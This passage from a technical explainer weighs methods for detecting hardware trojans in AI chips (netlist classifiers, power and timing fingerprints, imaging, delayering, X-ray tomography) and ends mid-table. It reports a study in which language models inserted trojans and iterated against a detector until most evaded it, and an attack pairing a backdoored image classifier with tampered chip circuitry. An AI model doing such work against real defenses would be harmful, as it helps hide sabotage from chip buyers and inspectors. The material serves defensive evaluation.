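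The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate (the share of clean designs that the detector flags), but its other scores can be used to estimate one. If the test set really had been balanced, with 100 infected and 100 clean designs, the detector would raise 92.3 real alarms, and its 98.66% precision would mean about 1.3 false ones, a rate of about 1.3%. With nine infected designs for every two clean ones, the rate would be about 5.6% based on the same precision, or about 7.2% based on the reported accuracy of 92.4%. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages over five runs and a single false alarm among two clean designs is already a 50% rate.

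Now suppose a company checks 10,000 licensed circuit blocks and one of them is infected. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it is surely much closer to this than to 40 in 51. The detector has a 92% chance of flagging the infected block, and it also flags many clean ones:

| Basis of the estimate | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,999 clean blocks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
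| Precision, if the test set were balanced | 1.3% | 125 | 1 in 137 |
| Precision, with the actual test set | 5.6% | 564 | 1 in 612 |
| Accuracy, with the actual test set | 7.2% | 715 | 1 in 776 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real even on the most favorable estimate. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a team would have to run the detector on more than 30,000 clean blocks without a false alarm.

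Engineers could still use the alarms to decide which blocks to check first with slower methods. On the middle estimate, an alarm raises the chance that a block is infected from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600.

Detectors that flag individual gates have the same problem on a larger scale. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, tested several on 11,392 gates, of which 72 belonged to trojans. The detector with the best balance of precision and recall found 50 of the 72 and also flagged 54 clean gates. That is 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates, and at the same rate a design with a billion gates would produce nearly five million. Still, only about half of the gates it flagged were clean, compared with about 95% for an older method from the same literature.

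Popryho and colleagues' ADVERSARIAL ranks the gates in a netlist by how unusual their connections are, rather than giving a yes or no. It rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters, then learns which connection patterns recur, without needing labeled trojans. Its average score was 0.84 (0.81 in the paper's conclusion). The score is roughly the chance that a random trojan gate ranks above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. An engineer who inspected the top 10% of the list would find 60% of the trojan gates on average.

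ADVERSARIAL can also handle much larger circuits than most detectors can. Its largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of them in trojans. About 90% of those 171 were in the top 10% of the list, but that top 10% is 987,000 nodes. The engineer may not have to check them all, since finding one gate can be enough to expose a trojan. In one circuit of 1,017 nodes, the first trojan gate was 34th on the list.

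Test circuits also look unusual, so Popryho and colleagues recommend filtering them out before the ranking. This shortens the list, but such a filter might well have removed both the hidden access in the ProASIC3 chip, which went through its factory test interface, and the undocumented registers in Apple's chips, which were probably a debugging tool.

### Small benchmarks and adaptive attackers

Much of this evidence comes from Trust-Hub, a collection of mostly small, familiar circuits such as serial ports and encryption cores. It often includes several infected versions of the same host circuit. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates a classifier's scores, using 16 netlists from only five host circuits.

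When Xiao and colleagues pooled all the gates and tested on random portions, a random forest, a standard classifier, found 85% of the trojan gates. When they withheld every version of one host from training and tested on that host, it found 39% on average, and only 7% for the serial port. The classifier and its settings were the same in both tests, but in the pooled test it had already seen nearly identical copies of the clean circuitry around each trojan. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that five hosts are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall score fell for all five. Whitten and colleagues also split their gates at random, so their results are probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar chip.

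Some of the benchmark trojans are poor examples. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) identifies some with no payload and others with a harmless payload that synthesis tools would delete. The trojans are also large relative to the circuits that contain them. They made up 0.69% of the gates in Xiao and colleagues' sample and almost 6% in the serial ports. In industrial designs, a trojan's share is typically far below 0.1%, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025). The same paper reports that detectors that do well on academic circuits often fail under these conditions. Researchers have little choice but to make their own examples, because nobody has published a confirmed trojan from a commercial AI chip.

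A real attacker could also test a trojan against known detectors and revise it. In *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four language models added trojans to four designs: a memory, an encryption core, a serial port and a processor. The detector was a group of neural networks trained on 884 clean and 3,536 infected designs. If it caught a trojan, the language model received the result and could try again, up to four attempts in total.

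Across 64 combinations of model, design and trojan type, 36% of the trojans escaped detection. In about 40% of the combinations, there was no working trojan to detect because the language model's design failed to compile or pass its functional tests. Sreekumar and colleagues include these failures in the 64% they count as detected, which overstates the detector's success. Among the working trojans, about six in ten escaped. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, got two of its 16 trojans past the detector on the first attempt and 11 by the fourth. Four of the remaining five were broken designs, so the detector stopped only one of the 12 working trojans.

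This is a serious problem for graph classifiers, although the setup favored the attacker, who could see the detector's confidence scores. A company can keep its detector private, but if it works like published ones, an attacker can practice on those. Information-flow tracking and formal proof may be more robust because they don't depend on a new trojan resembling old ones. Sreekumar and colleagues did not test them.

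### What the buyer doesn't have

All of these methods require access to the design. NVIDIA could use them on a block it licenses from another firm, if the vendor supplies readable code. The buyer of a commercial AI chip gets the finished chip and its documentation, but not the design. Hasan and colleagues could examine an NVIDIA accelerator only because the company had published its design. NVIDIA has not published the designs of its data center GPUs.

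*COVERT* (2026) proposes a way for buyers of ordinary processors to test a finished chip for trojans without seeing its design. It uses public documentation and open-source processor designs to work out which internal events are likely to be rare, and a language model helps write programs that cause those events. Running the programs on the chip should improve the odds of activating a trojan that depends on a rare event, but they could still miss the trigger. The method would probably be harder to apply to GPUs, which have fewer open designs to learn from.

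A government or large customer that persuaded NVIDIA to open its files would still learn only about the files it checked. An engineer who checks the register-transfer code can't see gates that a compromised synthesis tool adds afterward, and one who checks the netlist can't see a change inside a standard cell. If someone at the foundry altered the chip, none of the design house's files would show it. To find that kind of trojan, an inspector has to examine the chip itself, by measuring its power use or comparing its layers with the layout.

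## What can measurements of a finished chip reveal?

Gates that a foundry secretly adds take up space on the chip, draw current and slow down nearby signals. An inspector can look for these effects without damaging the chip, and so can test every chip in a shipment. This matters if an attacker altered only some of them.

### Why factory tests miss additions

Chipmakers test every chip before they sell it, but they are looking for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a gate that switches too slowly. Software reads the netlist, works out which defects could occur and generates input patterns that would expose them. A machine then feeds these patterns to the chip and checks the outputs.

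Because the software generates test patterns from the netlist, it generates none for gates that aren't in it. A test with 100% coverage exercises all of the intended circuit but may never activate gates that were added to it. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris reached full coverage of a small circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with 163 patterns. The circuit encrypts 64-bit blocks, so a trojan triggered by one particular block would almost certainly stay dormant during such a test.

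In functional testing, an engineer runs the chip on realistic tasks and checks its answers. Like simulation, this reveals a trojan only if a test happens to hit the trigger. Even a test of every possible input would miss a trojan that never changes an answer. Jin and Makris distinguish trojans that alter a signal inside the circuit from those that only read one and then, for example, transmit it by radio, which leaves the chip's answers correct.

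### Power fingerprints

Even a dormant trojan uses some power, because transistors draw current when they switch and leak a little when idle. Its trigger also has to monitor some of the chip's wires, so part of the trojan usually switches when their signals change. An inspector can put a small resistor in the chip's supply line and record the current with an oscilloscope while the chip processes a fixed set of inputs.

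In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using such recordings as fingerprints. The inspector records a few chips, takes them apart to confirm they are clean, and uses their recordings as the golden reference for the rest of the batch. Factories can't make transistors exactly alike, so even two clean chips never draw exactly the same current. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical technique to separate this process variation from other differences. They tested it on simulated RSA encryption circuits, with trojans between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit's size. Jin and Makris consider the method useful when the trojan is relatively large and the variation between chips is low, but warn that it could miss small trojans in complicated designs.

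Two July 2026 papers from California State University, Long Beach, apply machine learning to the same problem, using the same public collection of recordings from small circuits on an FPGA board. In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) used an AES encryption core and a serial port, with trojans that took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the circuit's area. They trained a neural network on recordings from trojan-free circuits to predict each power reading from the previous 50. If a chip's readings are harder to predict than a trojan-free chip's, it may contain a trojan.

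To find the smallest disturbance the method could detect, the researchers added random noise to clean recordings to stand in for a trojan. For dormant trojans, they report 92.2% accuracy at a noise level of 5% of peak power, 80.2% at 3%, and 55.7% at 1%, which is little better than guessing. They put the practical limit at about 3%. That may be optimistic, because random noise is unpredictable and so necessarily makes the predictions worse, whereas a real trojan might draw a regular current that disturbs them less. Senevirathne and colleagues acknowledge that real trojans may not behave like noise.

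The other paper, *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026), splits each recording into its frequencies, because a trojan driven by the chip's clock adds regular pulses. The method was tested on eight trojans that leak an encryption key. While the trojans were dormant, its accuracy averaged 89.6%, ranging from 77.3% to 100%. Accuracy reached 100% for one trojan because part of its circuitry runs even while it is dormant. Accuracy was lowest for a trojan that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current.

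These figures are less useful to an inspector than they look. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each trojan, on labeled recordings of that trojan from the same board. An inspector searching for an unknown trojan has no such recordings. The collection also covers only one or two boards, so it can't show how well either method works when chips vary normally. When Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated that variation, accuracy for dormant trojans fell to 80.4% at the highest level they tried.

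An attacker can also reduce the signal on purpose. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan that uses power gating, a standard technique for cutting power to idle parts of a chip. They showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant.

### Timing the signals

A trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip can be large compared with one path through it, so Jin and Makris measured how long signals take to travel along many separate paths. A gate added to a path delays the signal, and a trojan that only reads a wire also delays it slightly by adding electrical load.

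They simulated 990 clean copies of their 3,147-gate DES circuit, randomly varying the timing parameters by up to 7.5% to imitate manufacturing variation. With 163 test patterns and 64 outputs, each copy had 10,432 delays. Software condensed these into 64 three-dimensional plots, one for each output, and drew a boundary around the clean copies in each. A chip that fell far outside at least one boundary was suspect.

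The method detected every copy with a four-gate trojan that altered a signal, although the trojan was only 0.13% of the circuit. It was less reliable at detecting a 24-gate counter that only monitored a wire, because the counter added less delay. For this method, a trojan's position and connections therefore matter more than its size.

An engineer can measure a path's delay by raising the chip's clock frequency until the signal arrives too late. *LASCA*, a 2020 paper, compares such measurements with the delays that the design software predicted, and uses a neural network to allow for process variation. The method therefore needs no known clean chip, and it found close to 90% of trojans in simulation. But the inspector needs the designer's timing data, which an ordinary GPU buyer doesn't have.

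### Magnetic and infrared images

Power measurements usually combine the current of the whole chip into one number, while a magnetic image shows where the current flows. To make such an image, an inspector can lay a diamond on the chip while it runs. The diamond has a thin layer of deliberate defects, in which nitrogen atoms sit next to gaps in the crystal. Under green light the defects glow red, and the glow changes with the frequency of applied microwaves and the local magnetic field, so a camera can record the field across the chip's surface.

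Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, tried this on an FPGA whose package they had opened. Each image covered about 4 by 4 millimeters, with points about 6 micrometers apart, and took one to five minutes to record. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and another program grouped similar images. An inspector would then take apart one chip from each group and compare it with the layout. If that chip had a trojan, the others in its group probably would too.

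The method was 87% accurate for the larger trojans and 77% accurate across all sizes. It raised false alarms on 1.6% of clean measurements and missed 37% of those with a trojan. The smallest trigger it could detect made up 0.5% of the circuit's logic. Ashok and colleagues made detection easier by fixing the rest of the circuit in place, so that only the trojan differed, and by switching off unrelated parts of the chip.

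An earlier paper, *Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2020), used a diamond to image both opened and intact FPGAs, so opening the package isn't always necessary. A data center GPU would be harder to image. Its wiring faces down toward the package, so the diamond would have to sit on the back of the silicon, farther from the currents. The cooler also has to go there, which would make it difficult to take images while the GPU was under heavy load.

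Infrared imaging shows the chip's structure rather than its activity, so the chip can be switched off. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing chips through the back, using infrared LEDs and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board, so the buyer can inspect the part that will go into use without sending it to a laboratory.

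Huang photographed a touchscreen controller 3.9 millimeters wide and a processor 8 millimeters wide. The images clearly show memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of logic. In his sharpest image, each pixel covers about 1.1 micrometers. Even in an older 28-nanometer process, a logic gate is only about 0.8 micrometers tall, so the method can't show individual gates. It also can't detect trojans that change only the doping, the chemical impurities that determine how a transistor behaves.

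Huang proposes combining the infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. The test would mix data from normal operation into a checksum, so a trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the correct result. With enough data in the checksum, that circuitry would be large enough to show up in the images. This only works if the designer builds in a suitable self-test. Huang also notes that with a closed design, an inspector doesn't know what the image should look like.

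### A very small part of a very large chip

Most of these tests used circuits far smaller than a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and can draw 700 watts. A trojan with 4,000 transistors would make up one in every 20 million of them. If every transistor used equal power, the trojan would use 35 microwatts of the 700 watts, and a dormant trojan would probably use less.

Power draw normally varies by several percent between clean chips. A 3% variation is 21 watts, or 600,000 times the trojan's share. Averaging 10,000 recordings reduces random measurement noise by a factor of 100, but it doesn't reduce this variation, because a chip's manufacturing differences are the same in every recording.

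The gap is also clear if the results from small circuits are scaled up to 80 billion transistors:

| Study | Circuit | Smallest trojan or disturbance | Same share of 80 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, power | Simulated RSA circuits | 0.01% of area (smallest tested) | 8 million |
| Jin and Makris, delay | Simulated DES circuit with 3,147 gates | 0.13% of area | About 100 million |
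| Ashok and colleagues, magnetic field | Test circuits on an FPGA | 0.5% of logic | 400 million |
| Senevirathne and colleagues, power | Small FPGA circuits | 3% of peak power | 2.4 billion |

This comparison is too pessimistic for delay measurements, because having more paths on a chip doesn't make each one longer. But a GPU has an enormous number of paths, and the inspector would need test patterns that exercise the right one.

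The best way to improve the other methods' odds of finding a trojan is to measure a small part of the chip at a time. In *Self-Referencing* (2010), Du, Narasimhan and colleagues choose inputs that make one region as busy as possible while the others stay quiet. They then compare that region's current with those of other regions on the same chip. If the factory made a chip's transistors slightly fast, neighboring regions will all draw more current and the ratio between their currents will hardly change, but a trojan in one region will change it.

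The simplest example from Du and colleagues is a small arithmetic circuit with an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier and a shifter. A trojan in the subtractor raised the current when the circuit subtracted but not when it added. On larger designs, including a processor core with about 100,000 transistors, they report finding trojans smaller than 0.01% of the area, despite large simulated variation between chips. They argue that the method can work on bigger chips if the inspector divides them into more regions.

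In principle, that would make the 4,000-transistor trojan detectable, since it would be 4% of a region with 100,000 transistors. But an 80-billion-transistor chip has 800,000 such regions. If they shared 700 watts equally, each would draw about 0.9 milliwatts. The inspector would have to measure a change of 35 microwatts while the whole GPU draws tens of watts even when idle, and would need inputs that activate each region separately.

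GPUs are easier to inspect in one respect, because much of the chip consists of repeated blocks. The H100 has 132 active copies of its main processing block, so an inspector could run the same program on each copy and look for one that behaves differently. This might expose a trojan that a foundry insider added to a single copy, but not one in the block's design, which all 132 copies share.

Placing the sensor close to the circuit also reduces the background. A small antenna held just above the chip picks up electromagnetic emissions from the currents beneath it, with a resolution of about 60 micrometers according to a comparison by Ashok and colleagues. At the H100's average density, a square 60 micrometers wide contains about 350,000 transistors, so the example trojan would make up about 1% of them. But the antenna also picks up emissions from nearby circuits, and the inspector has to move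 it across the whole chip.

Designers can instead put sensors inside the chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches continuously, and it slows down when nearby circuits pull down the supply voltage. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2012) reports tests of a network of these oscillators in 40 chips with planted trojans. This is one of the few tests on custom silicon rather than an FPGA or a simulation, although the chips' 90-nanometer process was much coarser than those used for current AI chips. A buyer can't add such sensors to a finished GPU, and Ashok and colleagues point out that an attacker at the foundry could alter them.

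The size of the chip is less of a problem for infrared imaging, because each pixel covers only a small area. At the H100's average density, 4,000 transistors packed together would cover about 40 square micrometers, or some 30 pixels in Huang's sharpest image. An inspector with an image of a clean chip for comparison could see a change in brightness there. The full image would have more than 600 million pixels, which a computer could handle. A trojan with 100 transistors would cover less than one pixel, and an attacker could spread a larger one over many places.

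### Trojans that corrupt AI results

A trojan in an AI chip could change a model's answers. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind that is split between the model and the chip. The researchers slightly altered image classifiers so that up to three neurons, the small computing units in a model, produced unusually high values when an image contained a certain square pattern. One circuit in the chip detected these values, and another raised the score of the answer the attacker wanted.

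The simplest version used one neuron. When the altered model ran with the tampered hardware, it misclassified every image containing the pattern, across four standard image collections. The version with three neurons succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Without the tampered hardware, the model gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of these images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

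Two programs that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of the altered models. They also missed the ordinary, software-only backdoor that the researchers used for comparison, so this result doesn't show that dividing the attack made it harder to find. Two other programs, which look for suspicious inputs by examining what happens inside the model, provide better evidence. They caught more than 80% of the images that triggered the ordinary backdoor. They did no better than chance against HAMLOCK, because the model on its own still classified the images correctly.

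The added circuits are small. Amgain and colleagues estimated their size and power use from designs for three accelerators in a 45-nanometer process. The circuits took up at most 0.1% of an accelerator's area and used from less than 0.01% to 3.4% of its power. The highest power figure was for a very compact accelerator that used little power to begin with.

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware trojan undetectable, but they inferred this from its size without testing any hardware detection method. They argue that logic tests would need to search too many inputs, and that normal differences between chips would hide the trojan's power use. This is plausible for their largest accelerator but less convincing for the compact one. There the trojan, at 3.4%, is slightly above the limit Senevirathne and colleagues found for power measurements, and far above the smallest trojans Du and colleagues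 report finding. These studies used different circuits and measurements, so the question needs an experiment.

As a possible defense, the paper suggests checking the model and the hardware together. Chip-design software could compare the path a model's data should take with the chip's layout and look for anything extra. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, also recommends examining the manufactured silicon for even very small additions and monitoring the model's internal behavior while it runs. None of these is a ready-made test for a finished chip.

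The study covers custom accelerators for devices such as phones and cars, where the hardware maker may also install the model. It excludes commercial GPUs. A data center operator usually loads its own model onto a GPU, so an attacker would need to alter both the chip and the model, and might also need to control how software assigns the work. Bhunia expects the approach to extend to language models on custom accelerators, and his team is working on this.

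### Repeating the work on another maker's chip

HAMLOCK also suggests a way to catch this kind of trojan without examining the chip. The altered model gives the wrong answer only on tampered hardware, so an operator could run it on chips from two makers and compare the results.

Repeating every computation would roughly double the amount of computing needed, and the operator would have to maintain software for both chips. Checking a random sample takes less computing but catches less. If an operator rechecks 1% of requests after the fact, an attacker who uses the trigger once has a 1% chance of having that request rechecked. If the attacker uses it 100 times, the chance that at least one is rechecked rises to about 63%. Sampling could therefore expose an attacker who uses the trojan often, but probably not one who saves it for a single important moment.

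The operator has to compare the chips on a sample of real requests. A standard set of test questions will probably never include the trigger, for the same reason that factory tests don't.

Clean chips also give slightly different results because computers round numbers, which can make the answer depend on the order of the calculation. In a common 32-bit format, a computer that adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million gets 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 100 million from 100 million first and then adds 1, it gets 1. AI chips add up huge numbers of values, and different designs add them in different orders.

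For an image classifier, the operator can compare the final answers and ignore small differences in the scores. Language models are harder to compare, because one different word can change the rest of the output. The operator can avoid this by giving the second chip the first chip's text and comparing the two chips' probabilities for each next word. In training, small differences build up over many steps, so the operator would have to restart both chips from the same saved point and compare short stretches of training.

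All of these comparisons need a tolerance for normal rounding. HAMLOCK's large change to the scores would be easy to see, but a trojan that shifted results by less than the tolerance would go undetected. A difference above the tolerance could also come from a software bug or a faulty part, so it wouldn't prove there was a trojan. The operator would need to repeat the calculation, ideally on a third kind of chip, to find out which result was wrong.

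The two chips may also share suppliers. For example, NVIDIA and AMD both use the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for their leading AI chips. An AMD chip therefore provides a fairly independent check on NVIDIA's designers, but a weaker one on the foundry. To evade this check, an attacker at the foundry would still have to make two different designs produce the same error in response to the same trigger, which would be much harder than compromising one.

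Comparing a chip's results can't reveal a trojan that leaves them unchanged. A circuit that copied an encryption key or a model's parameters and leaked them by radio would pass every comparison, and so would a tracker or a kill switch that nobody had used yet. If the stolen data left through the data center's network, an operator might notice it by monitoring the traffic.

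## Can pictures of a chip's layers prove that it is clean?

Huang's infrared imaging leaves a chip intact but can't show individual gates. An electron microscope can show them, but a laboratory first has to strip the chip down, which destroys it. If the laboratory also has the designer's layout, it can compare the chip with the layout gate by gate, which can reveal even a dormant trojan. This comes closer to proof than any measurement of a running chip, but it checks only the chip that was destroyed and misses changes that don't show in the images.

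### From chip to picture

An electron microscope scans a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can show details a few nanometers wide. However, electrons don't travel far into the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so the image shows only the surface. A laboratory therefore has to work through the chip in stages:

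1. Technicians take the die out of its package.
2. They grind, polish or etch away material until the layer they want is at the surface. From the front, they reach the thick upper wiring first and the transistors last. From the back, they remove bare silicon and reach the transistors first.
3. The microscope takes thousands of pictures, and software joins them into one image of the layer.
4. Software lines up this image with the layout, which gives the position and type of every standard cell.
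5. For each cell, software compares the picture with the type listed in the layout. A person then examines the mismatches.
6. To check the wiring too, the technicians remove the layer and repeat the process on the next one.

Pictures taken from the back show the metal contacts to the transistors as bright dots against gray insulation and dark silicon. The pattern of dots usually identifies the type of cell. If the laboratory checks only these patterns, it has checked the gates but not the wires between them, so it could miss an attack that only rerouted a wire.

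### Forty changes in four chips

One of the few public tests on real chips is "Red team vs. blue team", which Endres Puschner and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team had four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer processes (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features). The team also had the chips' layouts, because one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed them for his doctorate.

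The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead. Each chip then differed from its file in a few places, and his colleagues had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. The comparison works the same way whether someone changes the chip or the file.

They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometer chip, the newest of the four. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one for every 3,000 cells.

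People can recheck 500 cells by hand, but an AI chip would produce far more alarms. If half of the H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has 4 billion such cells and, at the same rate, would produce about 1.3 million false alarms. One person checking one alarm a minute would need about 11 years of full-time work.

Changes in the newest chip, the 28-nanometer one, were also harder to find than the overall score suggests. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same images, lists the results for 24 changes in which one logic cell replaced another, six in each chip. The original method found only three of the six in the 28-nanometer chip. The other 16 of the 40 changes apparently involved filler cells, which occupy gaps in the layout and compute nothing.

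The reanalysis found all 24 swaps in the existing pictures with better software, which built a standard dot pattern for each type of cell from about 50 copies. It then flagged any cell whose dots matched another type better than the type shown in the layout. For the 28-nanometer chip, the computation took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review. The team had hoped that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would catch the swaps it had missed. A cleaner room would still help, since a speck of dust on the 28-nanometer chip can hide a whole row of cells.

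| Process | Swaps found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swaps found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 | Pairs of cells with identical dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The new method raised many false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip because the images contained bright flaws that looked like contacts. The older method handled these flaws better, so a laboratory would benefit from using both.

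### Gates that look the same

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem than the false alarms. Puschner's team chose replacement cells without regard to how similar they looked, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose lookalikes. The two cells in each pair in that column have the same width and pattern of contacts but do different jobs. Most pairs are opposites. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on unchanged.

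*Invisible Inversions* argues that sharper pictures won't solve this, because the contacts are in the same places. Uncovering the lowest layer of metal would help with some pairs but very little with the opposites. The paper also predicts that newer processes will be worse, because cells in the 28-nanometer library resembled one another more than cells in the three older libraries did. The prediction is plausible, but it rests on a single 28-nanometer library, and current AI chips are several generations newer.

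To show what an attacker could do, the researchers made two altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor, but did not manufacture either chip. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. Someone would notice this trojan as soon as an ordinary program did something it shouldn't be able to. Adding a trigger would hide it better but would take many more swaps, each needing a suitable lookalike cell in the right place.

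A designer can address this by telling the synthesis tool not to use the lookalike cells. In the 28-nanometer design, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased area, delay and power by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Only the designer can exclude the cells, and only before manufacture. A buyer could at most ask whether NVIDIA had done so.

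### Changes to the silicon itself

An attacker at the foundry can also alter a cell without replacing it. Dopants, the impurities in a transistor's silicon, make some areas carry current by electrons (n-type) and others by gaps where electrons are missing (p-type). A transistor needs each of these areas to be the correct type.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how to break an inverter by changing only its dopants. An inverter has one transistor that can connect its output to the power supply and another that can connect it to ground. With the wrong dopants, the first transistor always connects and the second never does, so the output is always 1. The metal wiring, the transistors' gate material and the outlines of their active areas stay the same.

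Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. By holding many of its internal bits constant, they could make each 128-bit output depend on only 32 unpredictable bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The output would still pass standard randomness tests, and the generator's built-in self-test would still produce the right checksum. In a second design, they altered two gates of an encryption circuit so that its power use revealed the key while its logic worked normally.

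They concluded that optical inspection cannot guarantee a trojan-free chip, partly because they expected the dopant changes to be extremely hard to see. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (2015), an extended version of a 2014 conference paper, that an electron microscope can show these changes. They made a chip using the same principle and stripped it down to the contacts just above the transistors. The electron beam charges these contacts differently depending on the silicon beneath, so they appear lighter or darker. From the images, the team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

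This refutes the claim that dopant trojans are practically invisible, but they are still hard to find. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that photographing the contact layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. *Invisible Inversions* adds that imaging an entire chip at this quality would be expensive and difficult. A laboratory that follows the ordinary procedure would probably still miss a dopant trojan.

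### How long would a GPU take?

The H100's die covers 814 square millimeters. If each pixel is 5 nanometers wide, an image of one layer has about 33 trillion pixels, or 33 terabytes at one byte per pixel. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would take about 38 days to image that layer.

The total depends on how many layers need such fine pixels. Suppose a chip has 16 layers, one of transistors and 15 of wiring. Photographing them all with 5-nanometer pixels would take about 600 days. But the upper wires are much thicker than the lower ones, so their layers may need less detail. If ten of the layers needed only 20-nanometer pixels, each of those would take less than two and a half days, and the total would fall to about 250 days.

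These figures are optimistic in some ways. They leave out the time for stripping layers, moving and focusing the microscope, overlapping the pictures and retaking bad ones. They are also based on pixels 5 nanometers wide, which may be too coarse to check the smallest features. Pixels half as wide would make each layer take four times as long. And if photographing the contacts to find dopant changes took 16 times as many images, that layer alone would need about 600 days.

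The time needed would fall almost in proportion to the number of microscopes. A laboratory could cut the die into ten pieces and photograph them at the same time, which would take 25 days instead of 250 but lose a little of the circuit along each cut. It could instead give each microscope a different chip, but then it would have to assume that the chips were identical, which may be what it wants to check. With ten or twenty microscopes, a government laboratory could photograph one GPU die within weeks. A Rubin GPU would take longer because it has a second compute die and memory stacks.

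### X-rays instead of stripping

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle a laboratory can image every layer without removing any. But no available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show structures as small as a chip's. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland avoid lenses by using ptychography. They aim an X-ray beam at one spot on the sample and record how the rays scatter. Then they move the sample by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the first, and record again. Software works out an image that fits all the recordings. The researchers repeat this from many angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional one, as in a hospital CT scan.

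*Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) describes how Holler and colleagues used the method on two chips in 2017. They imaged part of an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nanometers in about a day. The sample was only about 10 micrometers wide, and they had to cut it out with an ion beam. This destroyed the chip, although the X-ray measurement itself may have been non-destructive.

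They removed that limitation two years later with an instrument that tilts the axis of rotation, so a flat chip can stay whole. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* reports an overview of an area 300 micrometers square and a closer image, at 18.9-nanometer resolution, of a region 40 micrometers wide. The researchers still had to polish away most of the silicon on the back, so a buyer would be unlikely to want to put the chip into a server afterward.

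The current record is 4 nanometers, which Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the institute reached in 2024. They had found that their beam wobbled slightly and blurred the image. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, used the short exposures to work out where the beam had been, and added together the ones from the same position. The sample was less than 5 micrometers wide, and according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours.

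All of this requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, describe a machine small enough for an ordinary laboratory. They built it around an electron microscope, whose beam produces X-rays when it hits a thin layer of platinum on the sample. With a new detector, they collected 40 times as many X-rays as with their earlier one, in a twentieth of the time. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. That was fine enough to show the chip's 160-nanometer wires, but the chip came from an old 130-nanometer process, and the team had thinned it to six circuit layers on a thin layer of silicon.

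Extending these results to a whole H100 die shows how far they are from routine inspection:

| Result | Area imaged | Resolution | Time | Time for 814 mm² at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
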